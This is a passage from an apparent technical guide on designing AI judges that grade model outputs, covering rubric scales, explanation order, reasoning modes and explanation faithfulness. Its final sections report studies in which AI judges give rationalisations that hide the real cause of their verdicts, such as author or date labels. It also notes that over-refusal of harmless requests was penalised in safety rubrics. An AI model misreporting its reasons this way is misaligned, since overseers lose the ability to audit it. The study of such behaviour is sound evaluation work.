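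Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only scores 1 and 5 is enough, which suggests leaving out the descriptions in between. In their test, that version of the rubric correlated best with human scores, although the difference from the full rubric was small. Consistency remained generally high even without any score descriptions, as long as the rubric stated in general terms what to assess.

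A clarity criterion for the warfarin question could therefore be as short as this:

> The clarity score runs from 1 to 5. A response scores 1 if a person without medical training could not tell from it whether to take the ibuprofen. It scores 5 if its first sentence answers the question and it explains every medical term it uses.

The likely reason is that a judge can work out the middle of a scale from its ends, while vague descriptions of the middle add little. But the result comes from one benchmark and two judges, and was measured as correlation over the whole range. A hospital that rejects every response below 3 cares mostly about the line between 2 and 3, which the judge can't locate from descriptions of the two ends alone. In that case, the description of a 3 may be the most important one, and a yes/no criterion for "clear enough to send" might be better still.

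### How many points a scale should have

Researchers who compared numerical scales have reached different conclusions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend a scale from 0 to 5. They had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). The items came from six benchmarks, including MT-Bench and benchmarks for news summaries and sentence similarity.

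They used the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike Pearson's coefficient, it falls if a judge always scores too high. The table compares the judges' and students' average scores and shows how reliable each average was.

| Scale | Judges with students | Average difference, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the students | Reliability of the judges |
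|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The differences are small, and the poor result for 0 to 10 may be due as much to the students as to the judges. The judges were slightly more reliable on that scale than on the others. The six female students were about equally reliable on 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 (0.933 and 0.932), but the six male students' reliability fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The judges' agreement with the men also fell more than their agreement with the women. Twelve students are too few to show that 0 to 10 is a bad scale in general.

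The best scale also varied between benchmarks. It was 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, with 0.570 compared to 0.517 for 0 to 5, and 0 to 100 on sentence similarity. Each of these results is based on 25 items.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5 just as it could give 74 out of 100. Because they compared the range of numbers rather than how many different scores were possible, their result is not evidence against fine distinctions.

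Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied how fine the scale was in a test on sentiment and toxicity. Judges rated sentences in whole numbers from 1 to 7, −3 to 3 or 0 to 100, or in decimals from 0 to 1. After converting all ratings to the 1 to 7 scale, they found an average error per sentence of 0.44 points for the two finer scales and 0.55 for the two coarser ones.

Rounding could explain much of this advantage. The researchers compared each judge's score with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings, which is rarely a whole number. If that average is 4.4, the closest score on the 1 to 7 scale is 4, which is off by 0.4. A judge using a 0 to 100 scale can match the average almost exactly. The finer scale helps reproduce an average, but it may not help the judge tell a good response from a bad one.

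The coarser group also includes the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Switching scales could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, but when the −3 to 3 scale is excluded, the choice of scale changed toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average. The researchers attribute this to zero looking like a neutral value. A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0, meaning "not toxic", has placed it in the middle of the scale, because the lowest toxicity is −3. Converted to the 1 to 7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, where people might have given a 1.

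The −3 to 3 scale caused no such problem for sentiment, which has a real neutral point between negative and positive. Danger is more like toxicity, because a response can't be less than harmless, so a scale for the danger of medical advice should start at 0 or 1.

Choi and colleagues compared three-, five- and seven-point scales for rating the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of chatbot dialogues. They measured $\rho$, the share of variation in a judge's scores that reflects quality as the judge perceives it. Averaged over seven judges and the three criteria, $\rho$ was 0.80 with three points and 0.93 with either five or seven. Moving from three points to five therefore cut the share of measurement error from 20% to 7%, though they call the gain modest. With seven points, $\rho$ rose for some judges but fell for others, including Llama 4 Maverick, whose value for naturalness dropped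 from 0.94 to 0.81.

Some gain is to be expected, since a five-point score can carry more information than a three-point score. Because $\rho$ doesn't use human scores, a judge that reliably rewarded long replies would also do well on it.

The three sets of results conflict less than the headline recommendations do, because the researchers asked different questions of different judges.

| Source | Scales compared | Judges and task | Measure of success |
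|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, all with fractions | Six models, reasoning mode off; six mixed benchmarks | Absolute agreement with students who used the same scale |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 | Ten newer reasoning models; single sentences | Distance from average human ratings on a 1 to 7 scale |
| Choi and colleagues | Three, five and seven points | Seven models; chatbot dialogues | Precision of the judge's own scores |

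In Li and colleagues' experiment, the humans switched scales along with the AI judges, while in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's they always used a 1 to 7 scale. The newer reasoning models may also handle a range such as 0 to 100 better than older models, though neither team tested both kinds of model.

Five or six levels are a reasonable choice for a graded criterion like clarity. They avoid most of the imprecision that Choi and colleagues found with three points, and they are few enough for a person to say what separates a good score from a bad one. A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. The judge that scored from 0 to 100 used only about 20 of those values.

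A developer who needs finer distinctions can average several scores on a short scale. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five of GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5, and the result had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores. The correlation was 0.647 for the most common of the five scores and 0.635 for a single score produced without random sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B, the three correlations were 0.641, 0.625 and 0.593.

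Changing a scale can invalidate earlier comparisons. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how closely they agreed. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, and for Mistral 7B on MT-Bench it was 0.48. Rankings of judges can also change. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best three of ten judges on the seven-point scales but ranked eighth to tenth on 0 to 100. If a hospital graded last year's chatbot out of 10 and grades this year's out of 5, it should regrade a sample of the old responses using the new scale before concluding that the new chatbot is better.

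## Whether explaining first improves the verdict

People who say that explanations improve an AI judge may have different comparisons in mind: a judge that explains its verdict versus one that gives only the verdict, a judge that explains before the verdict versus one that explains after it, or a reasoning model versus an ordinary one.

Moving an explanation can affect the verdict differently from removing it. If a judge grades the warfarin pair better when it explains afterwards than when it doesn't explain at all, then asking for an explanation helps, but not because the judge reasons its way to the verdict. Two results described earlier don't contradict each other because they tested different changes. Wang, Li and colleagues moved GPT-4's explanation from after the scores to before them and gained about three questions out of 80. Wang, Zhang and Choi removed the explanation, and small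 judges scored better.

### Explaining before and after the score

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate machine-written news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chatbot replies from the Topical-Chat dataset, on four criteria each. They kept the description of the task and the criteria the same and changed only the closing instruction. One version asked for only the score, and another asked a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and left the form of the reply open. A third asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and a fourth asked for an analysis followed by a rating. For each text, the researchers averaged 20 sampled ratings. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings.

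| Criterion | Score only | Free text | Rate, then explain | Analyse, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: factual consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
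| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Replies: use of the supplied facts | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

Analysing before scoring gave the highest average. Explaining after scoring also beat giving only a score on all eight criteria, with nearly three quarters of the gain from analysing first. An explanation written after the score can't have informed it, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than the reasoning in the explanation.

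The evidence that the order matters is weak. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. For the summaries, the average Kendall correlation was 0.358 when the explanation came last and 0.356 when it came first. (For the replies, their table gives identical Kendall figures for the two orders on all four criteria. This is probably a copying error, since the Pearson figures differ.)

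An explanation can help even if the judge writes it after the score, because the request for it is part of the prompt and can change the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that will have to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ratings are easier to explain.

Chiang and Lee's free-text results count against the guess that asking for an explanation helps because the judge picks a score it can defend. Most of the free-text replies were just a number, as they were with the score-only prompt, and a judge that neither is asked for an explanation nor writes one has little reason to pick a defensible score. Yet the average correlation still rose by 0.093, about three quarters of the gain from explaining afterwards, and free text did better than rating and then explaining on four of the eight criteria. The words "score only" may have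 done some harm, or the free-text question may have helped by stating that 1 was the lowest score. Chiang and Lee conclude that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it does write.

A better test would be to have the judge follow its score with something irrelevant, such as a translation of the summary. If that raised the correlation as much as asking for reasons does, the guess would be wrong. If the guess is right, a developer could get the benefit with little extra compute by asking for an explanation and stopping the model after the score.

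Lowering the temperature, which makes sampled outputs less varied, also sharply reduced the score-only approach's correlation with human ratings but hardly affected the prompts that asked for an explanation. The score-only prompt in that test included G-Eval's list of evaluation steps, which often just paraphrased the criteria. In Chiang and Lee's main experiment, adding these steps raised the correlation for coherence of summaries from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319.

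These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Zhang and Choi, whose judges mostly performed better without an explanation. This may be partly because Wang, Zhang and Choi used one explanation per response, which tends to concentrate the judge's probability on a single score. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, each with its own explanation, so the average could still reflect the judge's uncertainty. Chiang and Lee also tested only GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current judges.

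### An essay scorer that did better with the score first

There is better evidence that a later explanation can improve an earlier score when the model is trained to write both. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small, 770-million-parameter model on about 13,000 school essays that people had scored for qualities such as organisation and word choice. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a one-sentence reason for each human score, and the small model learned to produce both the score and the reason.

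The researchers measured agreement with the human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa averaged 0.664 when the model learned only the scores, 0.682 when it learned to write the reason first, and 0.711 when it learned to write the score first. Writing the score first was better for all eleven qualities.

Training a model to explain its scores can improve them even when the explanation comes after the score, because the same weights produce both. For example, learning to write that an essay "lacks a clear and logical structure" changes the weights in ways that can also make the organisation scores it gives more accurate.

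Do and colleagues think that writing the reason first did worse because the model had no score to anchor the reason. The way they generated the training reasons probably contributed too. Llama had the correct score when it wrote each reason, so it was justifying a score it had been given. The small model had to write the same kind of justification for a new essay before choosing a score, and a wrong justification could then make the score wrong too. Reason-first training might have done better if Llama had written its reasons without seeing the scores.

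Prompting a judge doesn't change its weights, so this result provides little evidence about the best order for an ordinary grading prompt. The experiment suggests, however, that human-scored examples can matter far more than explanations. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the essays and explained its scores without seeing the human scores, its kappa averaged only 0.401.

### Explanations matter less when the prompt is complete

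Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses with and without writing feedback first. They also tested it without the criteria, the reference answer or both. The table shows the correlation between its scores and human scores on BiGGen Bench, and its consistency on EvalBiasBench, which contains answers that exploit judges' biases.

| Prompt | Correlation, score only | Correlation, feedback first | Consistency, score only | Consistency, feedback first |
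|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| No criteria | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| No reference answer | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.650 | 0.811 |

With a complete prompt, the feedback made no difference to the correlation. It helped a little when the criteria were missing and more when the reference answer was missing too. This is probably because writing feedback makes the judge decide what matters, which good criteria already specify.

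Asking for feedback helped much less than adding the criteria, though. Compared with a prompt that had neither, asking for feedback raised the correlation by 0.065, while adding the criteria and still asking only for a score raised it by 0.219. A hospital with a bare grading prompt would gain much more from writing down what a good answer about drug interactions contains than from asking the judge to explain its score.

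Writing feedback before scoring can also make a judge more consistent. On EvalBiasBench, GPT-4o's scores varied much more between attempts when it had no reference answer and wrote no feedback, even if it had the criteria. Either a reference answer or feedback largely fixed this. Perhaps the judge needs something to check a misleading answer against, and its own feedback can serve that purpose. But the researchers didn't report whether the more consistent scores were also more accurate.

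Averaging several scores gave some of the same improvement as feedback. The correlations in the table all use averages of five scores. When GPT-4o gave a single score without random sampling and had neither criteria nor a reference answer, feedback raised the correlation from 0.378 to 0.466, a larger gain than with averaging. With a complete prompt, the average of five scores without feedback correlated better with human scores (0.664) than a single score with feedback (0.635). Five numbers usually take far fewer output tokens than a paragraph, so Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging scores without feedback when the criteria are clear.

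Explaining helped GPT-3.5 in Chiang and Lee's study, even though their prompts also stated the criteria. It did not help GPT-4o when the prompt gave criteria but no reference answer. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its criteria were written for each question, so it may have had less to work out by explaining.

### Thirteen judges without their explanations

Both of those experiments used scores. Feng and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons by rerunning their SAGE consistency tests with a prompt that allowed only a verdict. The table covers nine of the 13 judges and shows how this changed the share of pairs on which each judge gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. As before, the responses in hard pairs are closer in quality.

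| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
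| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On easy pairs, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent. On hard pairs, it made 7 less consistent and 6 slightly or considerably more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation most, while the best can do without it on hard pairs.

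Several judges don't fit that pattern. With explanations, GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent of the 13 judges on hard pairs, but it improved without them. Without explanations, Qwen3 4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3 30B became far worse. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers offer as an example of a top judge, was the third least consistent on hard pairs with explanations. A developer can't safely predict from a judge's size or reputation whether it needs to explain, but can test this without human labels by swapping the order of the responses under each prompt.

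Explanations may help more on easy pairs because the responses differ in an obvious way. If response B recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, a judge that describes both responses will probably notice it. When two responses are about equally good, a judge can find something to praise in whichever it reads first, as GPT-4 did with the two answers about business etiquette in Japan. The judge then uses its explanation to justify a choice that depends on the order of the responses.

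These figures measure only consistency, so DeepSeek-V3's improvement doesn't show that its verdicts became more accurate.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning models are harder to compare with ordinary ones, because two models usually differ in many other ways. Some recent models avoid this problem by letting the user switch reasoning on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used three small Qwen3 models of this type in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The models chose the better response in pairs from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to improve the non-reasoning mode with a rubric, a reference answer from a stronger model, or seven graded examples. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model (4 billion parameters) and its average computation relative to the basic prompt.

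| Prompt or mode | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| With seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

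Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points for all three models and took much less computation than the seven examples, which made every prompt longer. The judge also became more consistent. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders for 91% of pairs on average, up from 83%, with the biggest gain on reasoning tasks. When the researchers padded the worse response, 83% of verdicts stayed the same with reasoning, up from 74%. That should help with a pair like the warfarin one, where the worse response is 300 words long.

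The exception was safety, where the rubric without reasoning beat reasoning without the rubric by 95.3% to 87.7% for the largest model and by 84.5% to 71.7% for the middle-sized one. The safety rubrics defined a correct refusal and required the judge to penalise refusals of harmless requests, a policy that a judge can't deduce by thinking longer. Jayarao and colleagues don't report results for a rubric combined with reasoning in their main comparison, although that would be the obvious choice for a developer with the budget for both.

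Reasoning also wasn't enough when the judge was too weak for the task. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 64% to 83% on chat but stayed below the 50% expected from random choice on harder chat and safety.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It did little for questions about safety or factual knowledge, and sometimes made the judge less accurate. From reading individual cases, the researchers found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, and harmful when it led the judge to bring in irrelevant considerations. For example, a judge of the warfarin pair might consider whether the user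 should be taking warfarin at all, and mark down response A for not discussing it.

When a judge reaches the same verdict with and without reasoning, the reasoning only adds computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a model that decides for each pair whether to switch reasoning on, to make the judge as accurate as possible within a fixed compute budget. They also designed it to handle pairs unlike those it was trained on, because a router tuned on one mix of questions may use too much computation, or choose the wrong mode, on another. Larger models, whose verdicts without reasoning were already more accurate, had less to gain from a router.

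### Why reasoning can fail to help with mathematics

*SLMJury* had 13 small judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, once with a limit of ten tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. On mathematics, eight of the 13 were less accurate when they could reason first.

The main difference is probably that these judges always had the correct answer, so they only had to compare two numbers instead of solving the problem or checking the steps. In such a simple comparison, a long chain of reasoning provides more opportunities for mistakes. The prompt for quick verdicts also told the judge to look only at the final answer, which was all that counted in the scoring. A judge that reasoned at length might reject a right answer because the response's working was faulty, and that would count as an error.

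On general tasks, eight of the 13 judges did better with reasoning, even though they had the correct answers there too. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. The researchers attribute such gains to commonsense inferences that are hard to make in ten tokens. Reasoning can therefore still help a judge that has a reference answer, although the reference can remove most of the benefit.

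The best judge was also different for open-ended scoring. Phi-4, a non-reasoning model, was the most accurate at marking answers right or wrong (89.6%), slightly ahead of its reasoning version (88.2%). When the judges scored MT-Bench conversations, the reasoning version came first, with a rank correlation of 0.57 against the scores of two much larger models, and Phi-4 came ninth with 0.21. People might not agree with the larger models' scores, though.

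### Reasoning and conflicting criteria

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help a judge keep several criteria apart. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that read both images and text. The models compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as logic or conciseness. The researchers mostly chose pairs in which people preferred different responses on different criteria. A judge counted as sensitive to such a trade-off if it also picked different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria.

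Other researchers had trained three models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason better by rewarding correct final answers. After this training, the models were less sensitive to trade-offs when judging responses to reasoning problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the training made the models worse at recognizing conflicts between criteria. Given the warfarin pair, such a judge might decide that A is better because it is accurate, and then also prefer A on depth and level of detail, where B is probably better.

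A larger model was a safer upgrade in this case. Qwen2.5-VL detected trade-offs in 66% of the conflicting reasoning items with 7 billion parameters and 77% with 72 billion, and its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 55% to 64%. But InternVL3 was slightly less accurate on these items with 78 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

Among the strongest models, reasoning made the most difference on tasks with something to verify. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 81% across the criteria for reasoning problems, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, averaged 70%. For open-ended tasks such as describing an image, both averaged about 70%, and GPT-4o did better on expressiveness. Differences in training may account for some of the gap.

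### How much reasoning a judge needs

Some models let the user choose how much they reason. In the experiment on Humanity's Last Exam described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort for ten such models. The setting changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and leniency by 2.3, and neither change was statistically significant. It changed 2% of individual verdicts, and 13.5% of those on the most disputed items, but these changes nearly cancelled out. Some may have been ordinary variation between runs.

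A model on low effort still reasons, so this doesn't show that judges can do without reasoning. The judges also had the verified answer to every question, as in *SLMJury*, which left them less to work out. Feng and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on hard pairs without reference answers, and its verdicts became more consistent as they raised the effort from low to high, though they call the improvement minor. Low effort is a reasonable default when the judge has an answer key, but a higher setting is worth testing when it doesn't, such as when it compares two pieces of medical advice.

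### Asking a reasoning model to explain as well

Many of today's judges reason before they answer, so an explanation-first prompt asks them to go over their reasons twice. If $x$ is again the prompt, $r$ the model's reasoning, $e$ the explanation and $v$ the verdict, then

$$P(r, e, v \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, r)\,P(v \mid x, r, e).$$

The model will often have reached a verdict in its reasoning before it begins the explanation. The explanation can then change the verdict only if it departs from that reasoning. Asking for an explanation might still help, because the request is part of $x$ and can influence what the model reasons about. Asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation after the score could change its rating in the same way.

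Two of the judges Feng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so the verdict-only prompt removed their written explanations but not their reasoning. Without the explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's inconsistency rose by one percentage point on easy pairs and fell by less than one on hard pairs, while DeepSeek-R1's rose by 2.7 points on easy pairs and 1.7 on hard ones. Explaining first may therefore have made DeepSeek-R1 slightly more consistent, but it made little difference for Gemini. Neither result shows whether explaining made the verdicts more accurate, and both models are from 2025.

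A controlled test would keep the judge, its reasoning effort, the criteria and the pairs the same, and vary only whether the prompt asks for a verdict alone, an explanation then a verdict, or a verdict then an explanation. It should include pairs without reference answers, since feedback was most useful to GPT-4o when the prompt left something out.

A developer can run this test on a few hundred pairs that experts have labelled. Suppose two prompts give different verdicts on 40 of 400 pairs, so exactly one prompt is right each time. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if one prompt is right on at least 27 of those 40, which is an accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points across all 400. If the gap is smaller and mistakes are not especially serious, the explanation is worth generating mainly when someone will read it, and then only if it gives the real reasons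 for the verdict.

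## Whether the written explanation is the real reason for the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it names the features of the responses that led the judge to its verdict, and a rationalisation if it gives a plausible reason that did not affect the verdict. Written reasons are useful for auditing a judge only if they are faithful, because a developer who relies on a rationalisation will fix the wrong thing.

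Suppose a judge prefers response B in the warfarin pair because of its table of doses. The explanation "B presents the doses in a clear table" would be faithful, though a poor reason to choose dangerous advice, while "B describes the interaction more accurately" would be a rationalisation. A correct verdict can also come with a rationalisation. A judge that favours whichever response comes first might choose A and write that A correctly warns of bleeding. A pharmacist would agree about the warning but couldn't tell from the explanation that the judge would have picked B if B had come first.

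To find out whether the explanation gives the real reason for the verdict, the auditor has to change a response and run the judge again, because reading the explanation more closely won't settle it. For example, the auditor could delete the warning from response A or the table from response B.

### Labels that should not matter

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start from a formal definition. Let $X$ be the texts, $e$ the explanation and $r$ the judge's ranking. The explanation is faithful if

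$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

which means that knowing the explanation doesn't change the probability of the verdict. This is an odd condition for an explanation-first judge, whose explanation is supposed to affect the verdict. If it does, the two sides differ and the explanation counts as unfaithful.

The experiments don't depend on that formula, though. They test what the researchers call cue invariance:

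$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

A cue such as a label naming the author should be irrelevant to the verdict. If the label changes the verdict while the texts stay the same, the texts alone can't explain the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance, where changing such a cue leaves the verdict the same, necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, a judge could ignore every label and still favor longer texts.

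The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In most tests, they compared two summaries with the same content, both written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions. The first had no labels. In the second, labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. The third swapped these labels, and the fourth used a credible but meaningless badge. In the fifth, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and was then told the labels were wrong.

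The researchers also compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and the second added four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, is their remedy. The judge first writes notes on each summary for each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. Once the notes are final, the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals decide the winner. For the warfarin pair, the judge would have to quote B's claim that the combination is usually fine before it could express a preference for B.

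The table shows the range across the five judges.

| Prompt | Ties, no labels | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, labelled as a language model's | Changed verdict after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 46–55% | 75–100% | 76–85% |
| With criteria | 71–84% | 10–21% | 66–92% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 3–9% | 4–9% | 5–22% |

Labels strongly affected the results with the first two prompts and hardly affected them with the third. But a preference for language models doesn't fully explain the plain judges' verdicts, because they still chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of pairs when the labels were swapped to favour summary 2. Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with both sets of labels, yet changed its verdict 76% of the time after the correction. Being told of a mistake may itself have caused some of these changes.

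Tapwal and colleagues don't show that judges using the evidence-first prompt still pick the better summary when there is one. Most of the summary pairs they tested really were ties, so a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly robust. The other two prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so some of the evidence-first prompt's advantage may come from the order alone.

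In a test closer to the warfarin problem, the researchers added redundant text to one summary. The share of verdicts favouring that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 with the criteria and at most 2 with evidence first. The explanations also matched the cue most often when the prompt listed criteria. Perhaps a criterion such as completeness lets the judge justify a preference for length.

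### Influences that explanations leave out

A label that changes a verdict is evidence of bias, but it is evidence of rationalisation only if the explanation leaves out the label's influence. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, with invented labels about when each text was written or who wrote it. The researchers swapped the labels to measure how much more often a response won when it had the favoured one, and counted how many explanations mentioned the label.

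These are some of the results:

| Judge and texts | Label | Shift towards the favoured label, in points | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
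| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

A judge can sensibly prefer one factual answer to another because of its date, since an answer from 1950 may be outdated. But the judge's explanation should then give that reason, and GPT-4o's explanations never did. Preferring one story to another because of its date is hard to defend.

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the label had almost no consistent effect on its choices. Whether an explanation mentions a feature therefore doesn't show whether that feature influenced the verdict.

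All six judges are older models, and the prompt again put the verdict before the reason.

### When the verdict repeats the prose

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had gpt-oss-120b check claims against evidence and write its reasoning before its verdict. Xu then measured the probability the model assigned to the verdict it printed. Across 279 responses, the median was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998. Xu concludes that the judge has already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and that the label only copies it.

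This fits the narrow distributions that Wang, Zhang and Choi found after explanations, and it means the label's probability can't show how uncertain the judge was earlier. It also suggests that the label depends on the explanation.

A label probability near 1 after the explanation doesn't show that the reasons given produced the verdict. A judge can name the winner before giving any reasons, as GPT-4 did with the book prices, and the matching label will then be almost certain whether or not the reasons mattered. Even when the conclusion comes last, the verdict may have been settled from the first sentence.

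A better test would be to edit the explanation and have the judge continue from the edited text. If changing "B overlooks the risk of bleeding" to "B covers the risk of bleeding" changed the verdict from A to B, that would show that the sentence affects the verdict. Xu's result comes from one model, and Xu didn't run this test.

### Reasons without weights

An explanation can list the right considerations without showing how the judge weighed them. In another of Xu's experiments, judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. On claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 verdicts for one side. The judges may have found one side more convincing, but a reader couldn't tell that from the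 lists.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) contains an example from a Thai bar exam. A human examiner and Claude 4.6 Opus both noted that an answer omitted the same decisive legal provision, but the examiner gave it 1.0 and Claude gave it 5.5. Someone comparing only their stated reasons would think they agreed.

When a judge scores each criterion and also chooses the overall verdict, the scores may not explain the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured how well judges' criterion scores accounted for their overall verdicts on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores left more than 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, so a developer would learn little from them about why one response won.

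### Calculating the score from checked evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage system that hands the weighing over to a program.

The first stage turns a human rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text, with rules for what counts as evidence. In the second, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites passages from the text. A program checks the citations and adds up the marks. A response that got 2, 1 and 0 on three items about safety would have half of the possible points, or a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The third stage uses texts that people have already scored, 200 in the main experiment, to convert these results into a final score. It fits a regression and then adjusts the scores so that their distribution matches that of the human scores.

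The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributes, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with human scores and gives standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Summaries (SummHF) | English learners' essays (DREsS) | Text from structured data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 (0.006) | 0.398 (0.031) | 0.529 (0.020) | 0.614 (0.029) |
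| Rubric not fixed | 0.677 (0.045) | 0.341 (0.031) | 0.506 (0.023) | 0.548 (0.041) |
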